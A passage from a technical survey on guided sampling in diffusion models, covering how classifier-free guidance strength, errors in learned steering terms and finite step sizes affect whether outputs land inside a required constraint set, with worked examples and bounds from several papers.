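| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

The two samplers agree only at $\gamma = 1$. Bradley and Nakkiran also show that, in continuous time, each guided step of the stochastic sampler is the sum of a deterministic denoising step for the ordinary conditional distribution and a small random step towards a sharpened version of it, with exponent $2\gamma - 1$ in place of $\gamma$. The random steps would reach the sharpened distribution if the sampler took many of them at every noise level, but it takes only one at each.

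For the deterministic sampler, Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive the output density exactly. If the sampler stops at a small noise level $\delta$, the density at $x$ is proportional to

$$p_\delta(x \mid c)^{\gamma}\,p_\delta(x)^{1-\gamma}\,\exp\!\Big(-\gamma(\gamma-1)\int_\delta^T \big\|\nabla \log p_s(c \mid X_s)\big\|^2\,ds\Big),$$

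where $X_s$ is the path that leads to $x$. The integral adds up the squared length of the steering term along that path, so outputs that needed a lot of steering become rarer than in the sharpened distribution. Jiang and Ma tested the formula on ten points around a circle, with a condition that makes four neighbouring points twice as likely as the other six. Sharpening would leave those four equally common. In 200,000 guided samples at $\gamma = 9$, the rarest of the four appeared only a tenth as often as the commonest. The two at the ends of the group, next to the unwanted points, had almost vanished.

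### Past the target and back

The effect is easiest to see when the classes do not overlap at all. The probability of the wanted class is then 1 on its own support and 0 on the others, so raising it to a power changes nothing, and the sharpened distribution is identical to the conditional one for every $\gamma \ge 1$. Guidance still moves the samples. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, analysed the deterministic sampler for two classes on a line, the wanted one on an interval $[a,b]$ to the right of zero and the other on its mirror image $[-b,-a]$. The steering term in this case is

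$$\nabla \log p_t(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-t}}{\sigma_t^2}\; q(x)\,\big(m_{\text{wanted}}(x) - m_{\text{other}}(x)\big),$$

where $q(x)$ is the probability that the noisy state $x$ came from the other class and the two $m$'s are the posterior means within each class. The difference between the means always points to the right. The push therefore fades only as $q$ does, and at strength $\gamma$ it remains important until $q$ has fallen to about $1/\gamma$. While there is still much noise, that happens only at a distance of order $\log \gamma$ to the right of zero, which for large $\gamma$ is well beyond $b$.

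The ordinary score then pulls the sample back. By the time the sample reaches $b$, too little of the run is left for it to move far from the edge. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, with probability approaching one as $\gamma$ grows, the output lies between $b\,(1 - 32/\sqrt{\ln(\gamma-1)})$ and $b$. The lower limit is positive only for $\gamma$ above about $10^{444}$, so the theorem describes a tendency but does not show that outputs land near the edge at any setting someone might use. They did not try to find the smallest $\gamma$ for which the result holds.

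If a class has no edge, samples can keep drifting outward as guidance gets stronger. For two Gaussian classes with means 1 and $-1$ and variance 1, the same paper proves that strongly guided outputs for the right-hand class lie above $\sqrt{\gamma-1}$ with high probability. At $x = 10$ the odds in favour of the right-hand class are $e^{20}$ to 1, although practically none of its data lie there. *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that for mixtures of Gaussians, under mild conditions, guidance raises the probability that the output belongs to the wanted class. But this theorem is about telling the classes apart, and an output can be easy to classify while resembling no real member of its class. With three Gaussians in a row, the gain in classification confidence also changes abruptly at a certain guidance strength.

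The return journey also depends on accurate scores in places where there are hardly any data. Chidambaram and colleagues show how little error is needed to prevent it. They take classes that are uniform on $[1,2]$ and $[-2,-1]$ and learned scores that are perfect up to some point $R$. Beyond $R$, both the conditional and the unconditional score equal $-x$, the score of pure Gaussian noise. The guided drift there is

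$$x - \gamma x + (\gamma-1)\,x = 0,$$

so a sample that reaches $R$ stops and never returns. Noised data rarely lie beyond $R$, so the average error of these scores is tiny, roughly $R\,e^{-R^2/2}$ apart from constants. By choosing $R = \ln(\gamma-1)/32$, the paper proves that the output is exactly $R$ with probability at least $1 - e^{-(\gamma-1)/8}$.

The theorem is about a specially built score. For every nonzero error level, however small, some score with that error makes nearly all outputs miss the data at some guidance strength. Other scores with the same average error may not have this effect, although the abstract states the result for "any nonzero level of score estimation error". The strengths are again far from those used in practice, since $R$ exceeds 2 only when $\gamma$ is above $e^{64}$, or about $6 \times 10^{27}$.

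Experiments show similar problems at ordinary strengths. With two classes on squares in the plane and numerically estimated scores, Chidambaram and colleagues found that samples bunched at the far edge. The best results came at $\gamma = 4$. At higher strengths, the average path overshot and came back, and some paths diverged. On ImageNet, they measured how far pixel values fell outside the valid range of 0 to 255 before clipping. This is a simple test of confinement because every training image lies in that range. In the example they show, where the model was guided towards tigers, 5 was the largest strength they tried that kept the outputs within the range. The sampler used a classifier, learned scores and only 25 steps, so the test does not separate the possible causes of out-of-range values.

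### Convergence to the target at every strength

Cao and colleagues ask whether guided samples end up near the right support in any number of dimensions, and prove that with exact functions they do, however strong the guidance. They assume that the data distribution is a mixture of finitely many classes, with these properties:

- Each class has a density whose support is compact (closed and bounded) and convex and has at least one interior point.
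- No two supports overlap.
- The target class has positive weight in the mixture, and its density stays above some positive number throughout its support $K_0$.

The score and the steering term must be exactly those of this mixture. Under these assumptions, every path of the deterministic sampler satisfies

$$\lim_{t \to T} \operatorname{dist}(x_t, K_0) = 0$$

for every starting point and every $\gamma \ge 1$. For the stochastic sampler the same holds with probability one. Since $K_0$ is closed, a path that converges to a point must converge to a point of $K_0$. Overshooting is thus always temporary in the ideal process.

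The proof first undoes the shrinking of the data by setting $z_t = e^{T-t}x_t$. For each class $j$, let $q_j(z)$ be the probability that the current state came from that class, $m_j(z)$ the posterior mean if it did, and $F_j = m_j(z) - z$. Because the support is convex, $m_j(z)$ lies in it, so $F_j$ is a force that pulls the sample towards class $j$. The guided deterministic sampler becomes

$$\frac{dz_t}{dt} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{T-t}^2}\Big[\gamma F_0 - (\gamma-1)\sum_j q_j F_j\Big] = \frac{1}{\sigma_{T-t}^2}\Big[F_0 + (\gamma-1)\sum_{j \ne 0} q_j\,(F_0 - F_j)\Big].$$

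At $\gamma = 1$ only the pull towards the target remains. Stronger guidance adds a repulsion from every other class and, as the second form of the equation shows, an equally weighted extra pull towards the target. The effect depends on which of the two is larger.

Late in the run, when there is little noise, $m_j(z)$ is close to the nearest point of class $j$, so the length of $F_j$ is roughly the distance to that class. If another class is nearer than the target, the extra pull is longer than the repulsion, and the net movement is towards the target. If the other class is clearly farther away, the repulsion would be longer, but $q_j$ is then exponentially small and the whole term is negligible. If the two distances are nearly equal, the two forces nearly cancel in the relevant direction. In each case, the basic pull $F_0$ eventually dominates.

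In symbols, for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a time after which

$$\frac{d}{dt}\operatorname{dist}(z_t, K_0) \le -\frac{1}{4\sigma_{T-t}^2}\operatorname{dist}(z_t, K_0)$$

whenever the distance exceeds $\varepsilon$. Near the end, $\sigma_{T-t}^2$ is about $2(T-t)$, so the rate of contraction grows without limit and brings the distance down to $\varepsilon$ before time $T$. After that it cannot rise above $\varepsilon$ again. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes, the distance tends to zero. The stochastic sampler has twice the drift plus random noise. At any fixed distance from the target, the growing drift eventually overwhelms the noise.

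### Finite steps and the experiments

Cao and colleagues extend both results to samplers that take discrete steps, using the update formula given earlier. Each step can be no longer than $\kappa$ or $\kappa$ times the time remaining after it, whichever is smaller. If $\kappa$ is below a threshold $\kappa_0$, the distance to the target again tends to zero. The threshold depends on the data and $\gamma$, and for the stochastic sampler also on $T$. The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of ever smaller steps that approaches $T$, so it doesn't give a number of steps after which a run is safe.

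The threshold may shrink as $\gamma$ grows. In the proof, holding the gradients fixed during a step introduces an error proportional to $\kappa\gamma^2$ that works against the contraction, so doubling the guidance strength could require steps a quarter as long. For the three discs in the plane, the constants in the proof give a threshold of very roughly $0.0001/\gamma^2$. The true threshold is surely larger, but the theorem as proved does not cover the experiments, which used $\kappa = 0.1$.

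In those experiments, $T$ was 5 and the sampler stopped at $\delta = 0.001$. It took steps of 0.1 until one unit of time remained, then made each step 1.1 times shorter than the last, for a total of a little over 110 steps. Cao and colleagues plotted paths towards the second disc for several starting points and guidance strengths, with both samplers, and every path ended at the target. They also drew 10,000 starting points from a Gaussian and guided them towards each of five shapes in turn, at several strengths. In the plots, the outputs either filled the right shape or clustered inside it. Because some of the shapes were not convex, Cao and colleagues conjectured that convexity is unnecessary.

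Readers can't tell from the plots how many outputs lie outside the target, and the paper gives no counts. Early stopping alone leaves 3% of outputs outside the second disc, which would be 300 points in a sample of 10,000.

### What is left when the run stops early

For the deterministic sampler, Jiang and Ma's formula shows that if a run stops before $T$, at any stopping level $\delta > 0$, its output density is positive everywhere. Outputs can therefore fall outside the target set, however strong the guidance.

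The contraction inequality gives only a weak bound on how far these samples are outside the target set. If it held throughout the last unit of time, it would guarantee only that the distance had shrunk to 36% of its earlier value when the sampler stops at $\delta = 0.001$. The real contraction is faster because, once the other classes no longer matter, the distance of a sample well outside the target falls roughly in proportion to the remaining noise. But such a sample therefore stays outside by nearly the same number of noise standard deviations for a long time.

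For a target with a flat edge and data spread evenly behind it, the equation has an exact solution. If guidance has carried a sample 1.5 beyond the edge when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the sample is still about 0.1 outside at $\delta = 0.001$, where the standard deviation has fallen to 0.045. It crosses the edge only when the remaining time is about one ten-millionth. Strong guidance produces this kind of path because its samples approach the target from beyond the far edge. A higher $\gamma$ can therefore increase the share of outputs still outside when the sampler stops, even though the limit is the same for all $\gamma$.

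An output slightly outside the target is harmless if the excluded region consists only of the other classes' supports. In the disc example, the nearest other disc is 1.1 away from the target. For any such gap, the theorem implies that the probability of landing in another class tends to zero as the stopping time approaches $T$, though it gives no rate.

### Which sets and which models the theorem covers

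The theorem requires the target to be the whole support of a labelled class, whereas the h-transform allows almost any set $S$. Two disjoint compact sets always have a gap between them, but a set defined by a threshold, such as all images with a nudity score below 0.5, usually has none, because the data continue across the threshold. The theorem does not apply to such a set, or to one half of a disc that the data fill completely.

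Requiring an interior point is also restrictive, because many researchers think that real images lie close to a thin, curved surface within the space of all pixel values, and such a surface has no interior. In *Understanding Guidance Scale in Diffusion Models from a Geometric Perspective*, Zhan, Li and Sugiyama (2026) prove that a larger guidance scale brings samples closer to the target for thin supports in the form of flat subspaces. However, their proof uses a substitute steering term based on the geometry of the subspaces, because the ordinary term was too hard to analyse.

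The most important assumption may be that the unconditional score belongs to the exact mixture. The proof relies on $q_j$ vanishing when the sample is near the target, which happens only if the unconditional model is accurate. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* that real unconditional models are much cruder than conditional ones, because they generate far worse images. The paper therefore represents the unconditional model by a single broad Gaussian and the conditional model by a mixture of Gaussians around the same centre. Guidance then moves each component outwards to $\gamma$ times its original offset from the centre, while a second effect draws the samples back towards the output that the sampler produces from zero noise.

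One of their examples has components at 3 and $-3$ with variance 1, and an unconditional model centred on 0. About 0.1% of the outputs are farther than 6 from zero at $\gamma = 1$, and their formula puts this share at about 93% at $\gamma = 3$. Stronger guidance therefore drives most samples out of the region where the target data lie, even though the sampler runs in continuous time and has no numerical errors.

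Cao and colleagues attribute implausible outputs at high guidance strength to score errors or coarse steps, not to guidance itself. The crude unconditional model's score is wrong for the mixture, so it fits this explanation, but its error is large and systematic. Their result still holds when score errors stay below a fixed bound everywhere, because the pull towards the target grows without limit near the end of sampling and eventually exceeds any such error.

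Training controls only the average squared error over noised data, and Cao and colleagues do not yet know how to extend the theorem to this case. The obstacle is the mismatch between the noised data and the states that a guided run visits. This mismatch depends on the guidance strength. Chidambaram and colleagues' frozen sampler shows that no bound on the average error is enough for all strengths at once. It does not rule out a guarantee for one fixed $\gamma$, because in that construction the strength has to grow as the error shrinks.

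## How do errors in the learned steering term become a risk of violation?

At a fixed guidance strength of $\gamma = 1$, a small error in the steering term can shift the sampler's outputs only by a limited amount. Several papers bound this shift, usually as a distance between the sampler's outputs and ideal outputs. Part of that distance has nothing to do with leaving the allowed set, so the risk of a violation can be much smaller than the distance. But the bounds rely on assumptions about the learned steering term that often don't hold for real networks, or that nobody can check.

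### From a steering error to a distance

Guo and colleagues use three quantities. The score error $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of the learned score over noised data, at the noise level where that error is largest. The steering error $\eta$ is the largest difference, over all times and states, between the learned steering term and the correct $\nabla \log h$. The number $\rho$ is again the lower limit on the share of real data that lies in $S$.

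Their bound adds up two gaps. One is between the real data in $S$ and those outputs of the pretrained model that happen to lie in $S$. If $d$ is the total variation distance between all the real data and all the model's outputs, restricting both to $S$ gives a distance of at most

$$\frac{3}{2\rho}\,d.$$

Restricting a distribution to $S$ discards everything outside $S$ and scales up the rest, which magnifies any mismatch by a factor of up to $1/\rho$. Before scaling, the probabilities that the two distributions give to $S$ differ by at most $d$, and the absolute differences between their densities within $S$ add up to at most $2d$, for a total of $3d$. Total variation distance is half the sum of absolute differences, so the restricted distributions are at most $3d/(2\rho)$ apart. With $\rho = 1\%$, a model that is off by 0.1% overall can be off by up to 15% among its allowed outputs.

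The other gap is between the pretrained model's allowed outputs and the outputs of the steered sampler. The exactly steered process and the learned one have the same noise and differ only in their drift. If $\mu$ is the learned steering term, Girsanov's theorem gives the KL divergence between their paths as

$$K = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}\int_0^T g(t)^2\,\big|\nabla \log h(t,Y_t) - \mu(t,Y_t)\big|^2\,dt \;\le\; \frac12\,g_{\max}^2\,\eta^2\,T,$$

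where the average is over exactly steered paths and $g_{\max}$ is the largest value of $g(t)$. The outputs cannot differ by more than the paths do, so by Pinsker's inequality their total variation distance is at most $\eta\,g_{\max}\sqrt{T}/2$.

Together, the two gaps give the main theorem:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}} \;\le\; \frac{3}{2\rho}\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_T, p_{\text{noise}}) + \Big(\frac{3\varepsilon}{2\rho} + \eta\Big)\sqrt{\frac{T}{2}}.$$

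The term with $\eta$ no longer contains $g_{\max}$. It agrees with the earlier bound if $g_{\max} = \sqrt2$, as in the standard process, but it is too small for a noisier process, which requires the earlier bound.

### The part that concerns violations

By definition, none of the pretrained model's allowed outputs lies outside $S$. Their distance from the steered outputs is therefore already a cap on the violation probability:

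$$P(\text{output outside } S) \;\le\; \frac{\eta\,g_{\max}\sqrt{T}}{2}.$$

The cap on the risk of violation does not depend on $\varepsilon$ or $\rho$. A poor score distorts the mix of allowed outputs but does not raise the cap. With $g_{\max} = T = 1$, a steering error of $\eta = 0.1$ gives a cap of 5%, however rare the allowed outputs are.

Such a small $\eta$ is hard to achieve near a boundary. In the half-line example, the correct push at position 0.9 is 15.3 when 1% of the run remains. A 10% error there gives an $\eta$ of about 1.5 and a cap of about 76%. When 0.1% remains, the correct push is 109, and a 10% error gives a cap above 100%.

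Assuming a uniform bound $\eta$ on the error in the steering term rules out the errors that cause violations. If $\eta$ is finite, the violation probability in continuous time is zero, not 5%, because a bounded change of drift cannot turn a zero probability into a positive one. But a network with bounded outputs has no finite $\eta$, because $\nabla \log h$ grows without limit.

The proof needs less than this assumption. It works whenever $K$ is finite, and $K$ averages the squared error over exactly steered paths, which seldom visit the states where the correct push is enormous. One can also get a better cap from $K$ than Pinsker's inequality gives. Suppose that one looks at each output only to see whether it lies in $S$. This cannot increase the KL divergence. The ideal outputs always lie in $S$ and the actual ones do so with probability $1-v$, so the divergence between the answers is $-\log(1-v)$.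 Since this is at most $K$, the violation probability $v$ satisfies

$$v \;\le\; 1 - e^{-K}.$$

In the half-line example it is possible to calculate both the cap and the true violation probability in continuous time.

| Error in the push | $K$ | Cap on violations | True violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% too weak throughout | 0.018 | 1.8% | 0 |
| 50% too weak throughout | 0.46 | 37% | 0 |
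| Switched off for the last 0.01% of the run | 0.014 | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Switched off for the last 1% of the run | 0.14 | 13% | 8.6% |
| Never switched on | 1.84 | 84% | 84% |

A push that is too weak by a constant percentage still grows without limit, and in this example half the correct strength is enough to bring every path above 1. If the push is instead perfect until the last 1% of the run and then stops, more than 8% of outputs end outside the restricted set. The risk of violation therefore depends mostly on whether the learned term keeps growing near the boundary at the end of the run, which its average accuracy may not show.

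### Can anyone calculate the cap?

For an image model, both the correct push and $K$ are unknown. Training gives some information about the average error over unsteered paths, but $K$ depends on the average over steered paths. Guo and colleagues point out this difference but conjecture that it does not matter, because a sufficiently flexible network would learn the steering term accurately at every state.

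A lemma in *WEIRDO* (2026), a paper on learning the h-function, limits how different the two averages can be. At each time, the density of the exactly steered process is the unsteered density multiplied by $h$ and rescaled. For a yes-or-no condition, steering can make no state more than $1/a$ times as common, where $a$ is the share of unsteered outputs in $S$. The average squared error over exactly steered runs is therefore at most $1/a$ times the training average. This factor is about 6 in the half-line example and 10,000 if one output in 10,000 is allowed. The comparison stops being useful near the end of a run, because unsteered paths about to finish outside $S$ have huge correct pushes. These dominate the training average even though an exactly steered run never follows such paths to the end. The sampling guarantee in *WEIRDO* covers only a window of times and does not account for error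 in the starting distribution.

Guo and colleagues also show that, under favourable conditions, the error in $h$ after $n$ updates falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, down to a floor that depends on how well the network can represent $h$. These conditions include a single stable solution for the network's weights, which is unrealistic for a deep network. They give no explicit bound on one of the error terms for the slope of $h$. Their estimate of $\eta$, which they call heuristic, adds the errors in $h$ and its slope without accounting for the division by $h$. The theory therefore does not provide a value of $\eta$ for the cap.

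Guo and colleagues' distance bound also leaves out the error from starting the steered run in ordinary noise. If the steering term is exact, this error changes the proportions of the outputs, but they all stay within the restricted set. Omitting discretisation error is more serious. Both lemmas compare continuous-time processes, and Guo and colleagues leave the choice of steps to whatever scheme the pretrained model already uses.

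### Why the Wasserstein bound does not help

Guo and colleagues' second theorem bounds the Wasserstein-2 distance to the real allowed data, but this does not bound the probability of violation. The bound is the starting error, which decays exponentially with $T$, plus a constant times the sum of the score error, the steering error and a term for errors in the slope of the drift.

The theorem also assumes that $h$ is strongly log-concave at all times. This means that for some fixed $\kappa > 0$ and any two states $x$ and $y$,

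$$\log h\big(t,\tfrac{x+y}{2}\big) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\log h(t,x) + \tfrac12\log h(t,y) + \tfrac{\kappa}{8}\,|x-y|^2.$$

If $x$ and $y$ are interior points of $S$, $h$ tends to 1 at both as the run ends. The inequality would then require $h$ to exceed 1 at the midpoint, which is impossible for a probability. The assumption therefore fails for every allowed set with an interior. Ordinary log-concavity, with $\kappa = 0$, avoids this contradiction but still requires $S$ to be convex.

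### What happened in the experiments

Guo and colleagues experimentally compare their simpler method, which differentiates the learned $h$, with their two-network method. In a one-dimensional test, the data are Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and the outputs must exceed 3. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, is 0.069 for the simpler method and 0.044 for the two-network method.

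These figures also put an upper bound on the violation rate, which the paper does not report. The correct distribution has no probability below 3, so the share of outputs below 3 cannot exceed the largest gap. At most 6.9% of outputs violated the constraint with the simpler method, and at most 4.4% with two networks. Guo and colleagues describe both fits as close, but the p-values, $7 \times 10^{-126}$ and $4 \times 10^{-50}$, show that chance cannot explain the remaining differences.

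In two dimensions, with both coordinates required to exceed 1, the Wasserstein-2 distance to the target was 0.345 for the simpler method and 0.077 for the two-network method. A distance of 0.077 means that at most about 9% of outputs lie farther than 0.25 from $S$, but it doesn't limit how many lie just outside $S$.

In a finance test, Guo and colleagues steered a pretrained model to generate 64-day price histories of four American stocks in which Tesla loses more than 5% over the last ten days. The sampler is deterministic, and the guidance strength $\gamma$ is tunable. Among the pretrained model's own outputs that meet the condition, a portfolio with equal amounts of each stock has an average return of $-2.2\%$ over the last five days. At $\gamma = 1$, the theoretically correct strength, the steered outputs averaged $-0.01\%$ with the simpler method and $-0.36\%$ with the two-network method.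 Guo and colleagues chose $\gamma = 5$ for the simpler method and $\gamma = 2$ for the other, which brought the averages to $-1.3\%$ and $-1.1\%$. Because the best strengths were so far above 1, the learned steering term seems to have been much too weak. Guo and colleagues do not report how many steered histories met the condition.

The clearest figure on violations comes from an example with waiting times, which follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 in the data and must exceed 1 in the outputs. About 9% of the steered outputs fell below 1, compared with 63% of the original data. Guo and colleagues present this as an advantage because the user can soften the constraint by adjusting the steering strength, and they call the result more realistic than strict conditioning. That may be reasonable for a simulation, but a 9% violation rate is far from the paper's stated aim of constraints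 that hold with probability one.

The softness also affected a simulation that used the samples. It modeled a hospital in flu season by requiring short times between arrivals and long treatment times. Queues grew without limit with both strictly conditioned and steered times, but more slowly with the steered ones, which included milder cases. A planner who treated the steered samples as a strict stress test would underestimate how fast the queues grow.

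### From a classifier's loss to its gradient

Most classifiers used for guidance learn by minimizing cross-entropy, which penalises them for giving the correct label a low probability. On average, this loss equals the unavoidable uncertainty about the label plus the KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the classifier's. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) examines when a small divergence also ensures an accurate gradient.

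Without further conditions, a small KL divergence does not guarantee an accurate steering term. Multiplying the true probability by $1 + \delta\sin(nx_1)$ adds a small, rapid ripple along the first coordinate. In a 50-dimensional test with $\delta = 1/\sqrt{n}$, raising $n$ from 10 to 1,000 reduced the KL divergence from about 0.02 to 0.002 but increased the mean squared error of the steering term from about 4 to 300.

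Smoothness prevents this. The theorem assumes bounded data and a twice-differentiable classifier. The first and second derivatives of its log-probability must also stay within limits that the true log-probability satisfies. If the KL divergence at noise level $t$ is then $\varepsilon_c^2$, the mean squared steering error is at most of order

$$\frac{D\,\varepsilon_c}{\sigma_t^2\,\rho},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $D$ is the number of dimensions and $\rho$ is now the share of the wanted class. The average is over noised data of that class, which is the distribution that $K$ requires. Halving this mean squared error takes a fourfold reduction in the divergence, and Sahu and colleagues construct an example to prove that this rate cannot be improved. The factor $1/\sigma_t^2$ makes the bound weakest at the end of the run. If the sampler stops at $\delta = 0.001$, the factor has reached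 500.

A developer could hardly verify these conditions. Sahu and colleagues say that typical deep networks may not satisfy the limits on the derivatives. The theorem also requires $\varepsilon_c^2$ to be at most $\rho^2/2$, which is 0.005 for ten equally common classes. In their test on handwritten digits, the classifiers' cross-entropy was 0.40. An unknown part of this comes from images too noisy for anyone to read, so the cross-entropy does not show whether the divergence is below 0.005.

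The digit test does support the advice to prefer smooth classifiers. Sahu and colleagues trained two classifiers that differed only in their activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions between layers. One used smooth functions and the other functions with kinks. Their accuracies (86.7% and 86.1%) and losses were nearly equal, but the smooth classifier had much smaller gradients and second derivatives. A separate classifier also recognised the intended digit more often in images guided by the smooth classifier.

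Unlike Guo and colleagues, they also prove a bound for a sampler with finite steps. Let $\varepsilon_s^2$ and $\varepsilon_g^2$ be the squared errors of the score and the steering term, added up over the run, and let $R$ be the largest distance of any data point from zero. With $N$ steps whose size $\kappa$ controls, the KL divergence from the ideal guided process to the sampler's output is at most

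$$\frac{C}{\rho^{\gamma}}\left(\varepsilon_s^2 + \gamma^2\varepsilon_g^2 + \kappa\,(T+\kappa N)\,\big(\gamma^2+(\gamma-1)^2\big)\,(D+R^2) + \frac{\gamma^2 e^{-2T}\,(D+R^2)}{\rho^{\gamma}}\right).$$

For one of a thousand equally common classes, the factor $1/\rho^{\gamma}$ is 1,000 at $\gamma = 1$ and a billion at $\gamma = 3$. The constant $C$ has no stated value. The ideal process in this comparison stops early, so some of its outputs may lie outside $S$. At $\gamma > 1$, it also no longer targets the conditional distribution.

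The score error appears in this bound, and for a classifier of this kind it does add to the risk of violation. An ordinary classifier learns from noised real data, so its gradient is correct for a sampler with an exact score. If the score is wrong, even a perfect classifier pushes by the wrong amount. Guo and colleagues' networks instead learn from the pretrained sampler's own runs, so the function they approximate already takes the sampler's errors into account.

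### Bounds for steering without training

Zhu and colleagues estimate the push from trial runs at each step, so they can reduce the error by using more runs. They prove that with $M$ trial runs the mean squared error falls as $M^{-1/6}$, up to logarithmic factors. The total variation bound contains the square root of this error, so halving that part of the bound takes about 4,000 times as many runs. The error bound also grows as the noise in the last steps shrinks. As with Guo and colleagues, the term that includes $1/\rho$ concerns the quality of the pretrained model and does not count towards violations.

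Their theorem includes a term for finite steps, but it assumes that the mean squared change of $\nabla \log h$ within any step stays below some constant. This assumption fails in the last step at a sharp boundary. In the half-line example, the mean square of the correct push grows like one over the square root of the remaining time. The theorem also does not cover the faster version that Zhu and colleagues use in practice, which replaces each trial run with a quick estimate of where it would end. In a test with an image generator, each image took about 40 seconds with full trial runs and 1.7 seconds with quick estimates. The two versions raised an aesthetic score by similar amounts, but the score was a graded reward, not a constraint.

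*Training-Free Guided Diffusion for Planning* (ICML 2026) directly bounds the probability that a robot's plan satisfies its constraints, which is the right quantity when the robot must avoid obstacles. It derives the bound from the discrepancy between ideal guidance, given by the h-transform, and approximate guidance. The experiments include navigation from instructions in ordinary language. The analysis is in continuous time, however, so a guarantee for an actual planner would also have to include the error from its finite steps. Calculating the risk would require knowing how far the planner's guidance is from the ideal.

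Many methods for repairing images use a cruder correction. They combine the ordinary score with a simple formula that pulls the sample towards the known pixels. Liang, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Theory on Score-Mismatched Diffusion Models and Zero-Shot Conditional Samplers*, analyse such methods as samplers that follow the wrong score. If $\Delta_k$ is the difference between the correct conditional score and the one in use at step $k$, and $\beta_k$ is the variance of the noise that the forward process adds there, their bound on the KL divergence contains the term

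$$\sum_k \beta_k\,\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta_k|^2.$$

This is the finite-step counterpart of $K$. The other terms shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps if the mismatch is moderate, the log-densities have well-behaved derivatives, and the network's error also falls as the number of steps grows. Liang and colleagues show that the first two conditions hold for bounded data and for certain mixtures of Gaussians.

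They also derive the correction that minimises the mismatch when the known information is a linear function of the image. For mixtures of Gaussians, their bound on the divergence is still of order $D$ even with this correction. If the divergence were that large, the cap $1 - e^{-K}$ would be practically 100% for any image. When the known pixels are exact, the allowed set is also infinitely thin, and the theorem then compares the output with a slightly noisy version of the target, which almost never matches the pixels exactly. Taking more steps does not make up for a wrong steering term, because it reduces the other terms of the bound but not the mismatch term.

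## How does the step size affect violations?

Even with an exact steering term, a sampler that takes finite steps can end outside the allowed set $S$. In the half-line example, where outputs must exceed 1, a last step of length 0.01 with fresh noise leaves about 4% of outputs outside $S$. If that step adds no noise, every output lies in $S$. The same is true for any convex $S$ if the steering term is exact and $\gamma = 1$. Real steering terms are inexact and often stronger, so long steps can leave samples short of $S$ or carry them past it.

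### A last step with fresh noise

Suppose that the sampler follows the exactly steered process up to time $1-\Delta$ and then takes one step of length $\Delta$ to the end. It calculates the push at its current position $y$, holds it fixed, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sqrt\Delta$. Let $z = (y-1)/\sqrt\Delta$ be the distance from the boundary in units of $\sqrt\Delta$, negative outside $S$. The output is

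$$1 + \sqrt\Delta\,\Big(z + \frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)} + \xi\Big),$$

where $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise. It falls below 1 with probability $\Phi\big(-z-\varphi(z)/\Phi(z)\big)$, which depends on $y$ and $\Delta$ only through $z$.

| $z$ | Position if $\Delta = 0.01$ | Position if $\Delta = 0.0001$ | Chance of ending outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-2$ | 0.8 | 0.98 | 35% |
| $-1$ | 0.9 | 0.99 | 30% |
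| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 21% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.02 | 2% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.03 | 0.1% |

Given the position $y$, the correct distribution of the endpoint is a Gaussian around $y$ with everything below 1 cut off. The push gives the endpoint exactly the mean of this truncated distribution, but the noise is still an ordinary Gaussian, so the endpoint can fall below 1.

Shortening the step does not make it safer for a path at a given $z$. It only narrows the layer around the boundary in which paths are at risk, and so reduces the number of paths in it. Under exact steering, the density of paths at time $1-\Delta$ is the unsteered density multiplied by $h/P(S)$. Inside the layer, $h$ is $\Phi(z)$ and the unsteered density is close to $p(1)$, the density of unsteered outputs at the boundary. To leading order, the violation probability is therefore

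$$\sqrt\Delta\;\frac{p(1)}{P(S)}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\Phi(z)\,\Phi\Big(-z-\frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)}\Big)\,dz \;\approx\; 0.27\,\sqrt\Delta\;\frac{p(1)}{P(S)}.$$

With $p(1) = 0.242$ and $P(S) = 0.159$, this gives a violation rate of 4.1% at $\Delta = 0.01$ and 0.41% at $\Delta = 0.0001$. Without the leading-order approximation, the first figure is 4.0%. Making the last step 100 times shorter reduces violations only tenfold, and reducing them to one in 10,000 takes a last step of about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. The constant 0.27 applies only if the process is simulated exactly up to the last step. In a real run, the earlier steps are also finite, which changes how many paths arrive near the boundary.

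The factor $\sqrt\Delta$ agrees with classical results on the Euler scheme, the standard method of simulating a random process by holding its drift fixed during each step. *Stopped diffusion processes* (Gobet and Menozzi, 2007) studies simulations that stop when the process leaves a region. A simulated path first lands outside the region at a distance of order $\sqrt\Delta$ from the boundary, and estimates based on the simulation have an error of the same order. Moving the boundary inwards by $0.5826\sqrt\Delta$ times the size of the noise perpendicular to it makes the error smaller than order $\sqrt\Delta$.

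That shift corrects an average and is not meant to prevent exits. If the half-line sampler steers towards a set smaller by the same amount, 0.058 at $\Delta = 0.01$, violations of the original constraint fall from 4% to about 1.5%. A margin of $3\sqrt\Delta = 0.3$ reduces them to about one in 60,000, but the sampler then steers away from 39% of the outputs it should be able to produce. At $\Delta = 0.0001$, a margin of $3\sqrt\Delta$ is only 0.03, and the sampler steers away from only 4.5% of those outputs. Short steps with a small margin therefore work much better than short steps alone, provided that the steering term for the smaller set is available.

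### A last step without noise

Many samplers add no noise in the last step and output the network's prediction of the clean data. What this prediction becomes under steering follows from an identity in Jaiswal and Farooque (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*. Let $m^S_t(x)$ be the average of all clean outputs in $S$ that could have produced the noisy state $x$, weighted by how likely each is. The exact steering term is then

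$$\nabla \log h_t(x) = \frac{e^{-t}}{\sigma_t^2}\,\big(m^S_t(x) - m_t(x)\big),$$

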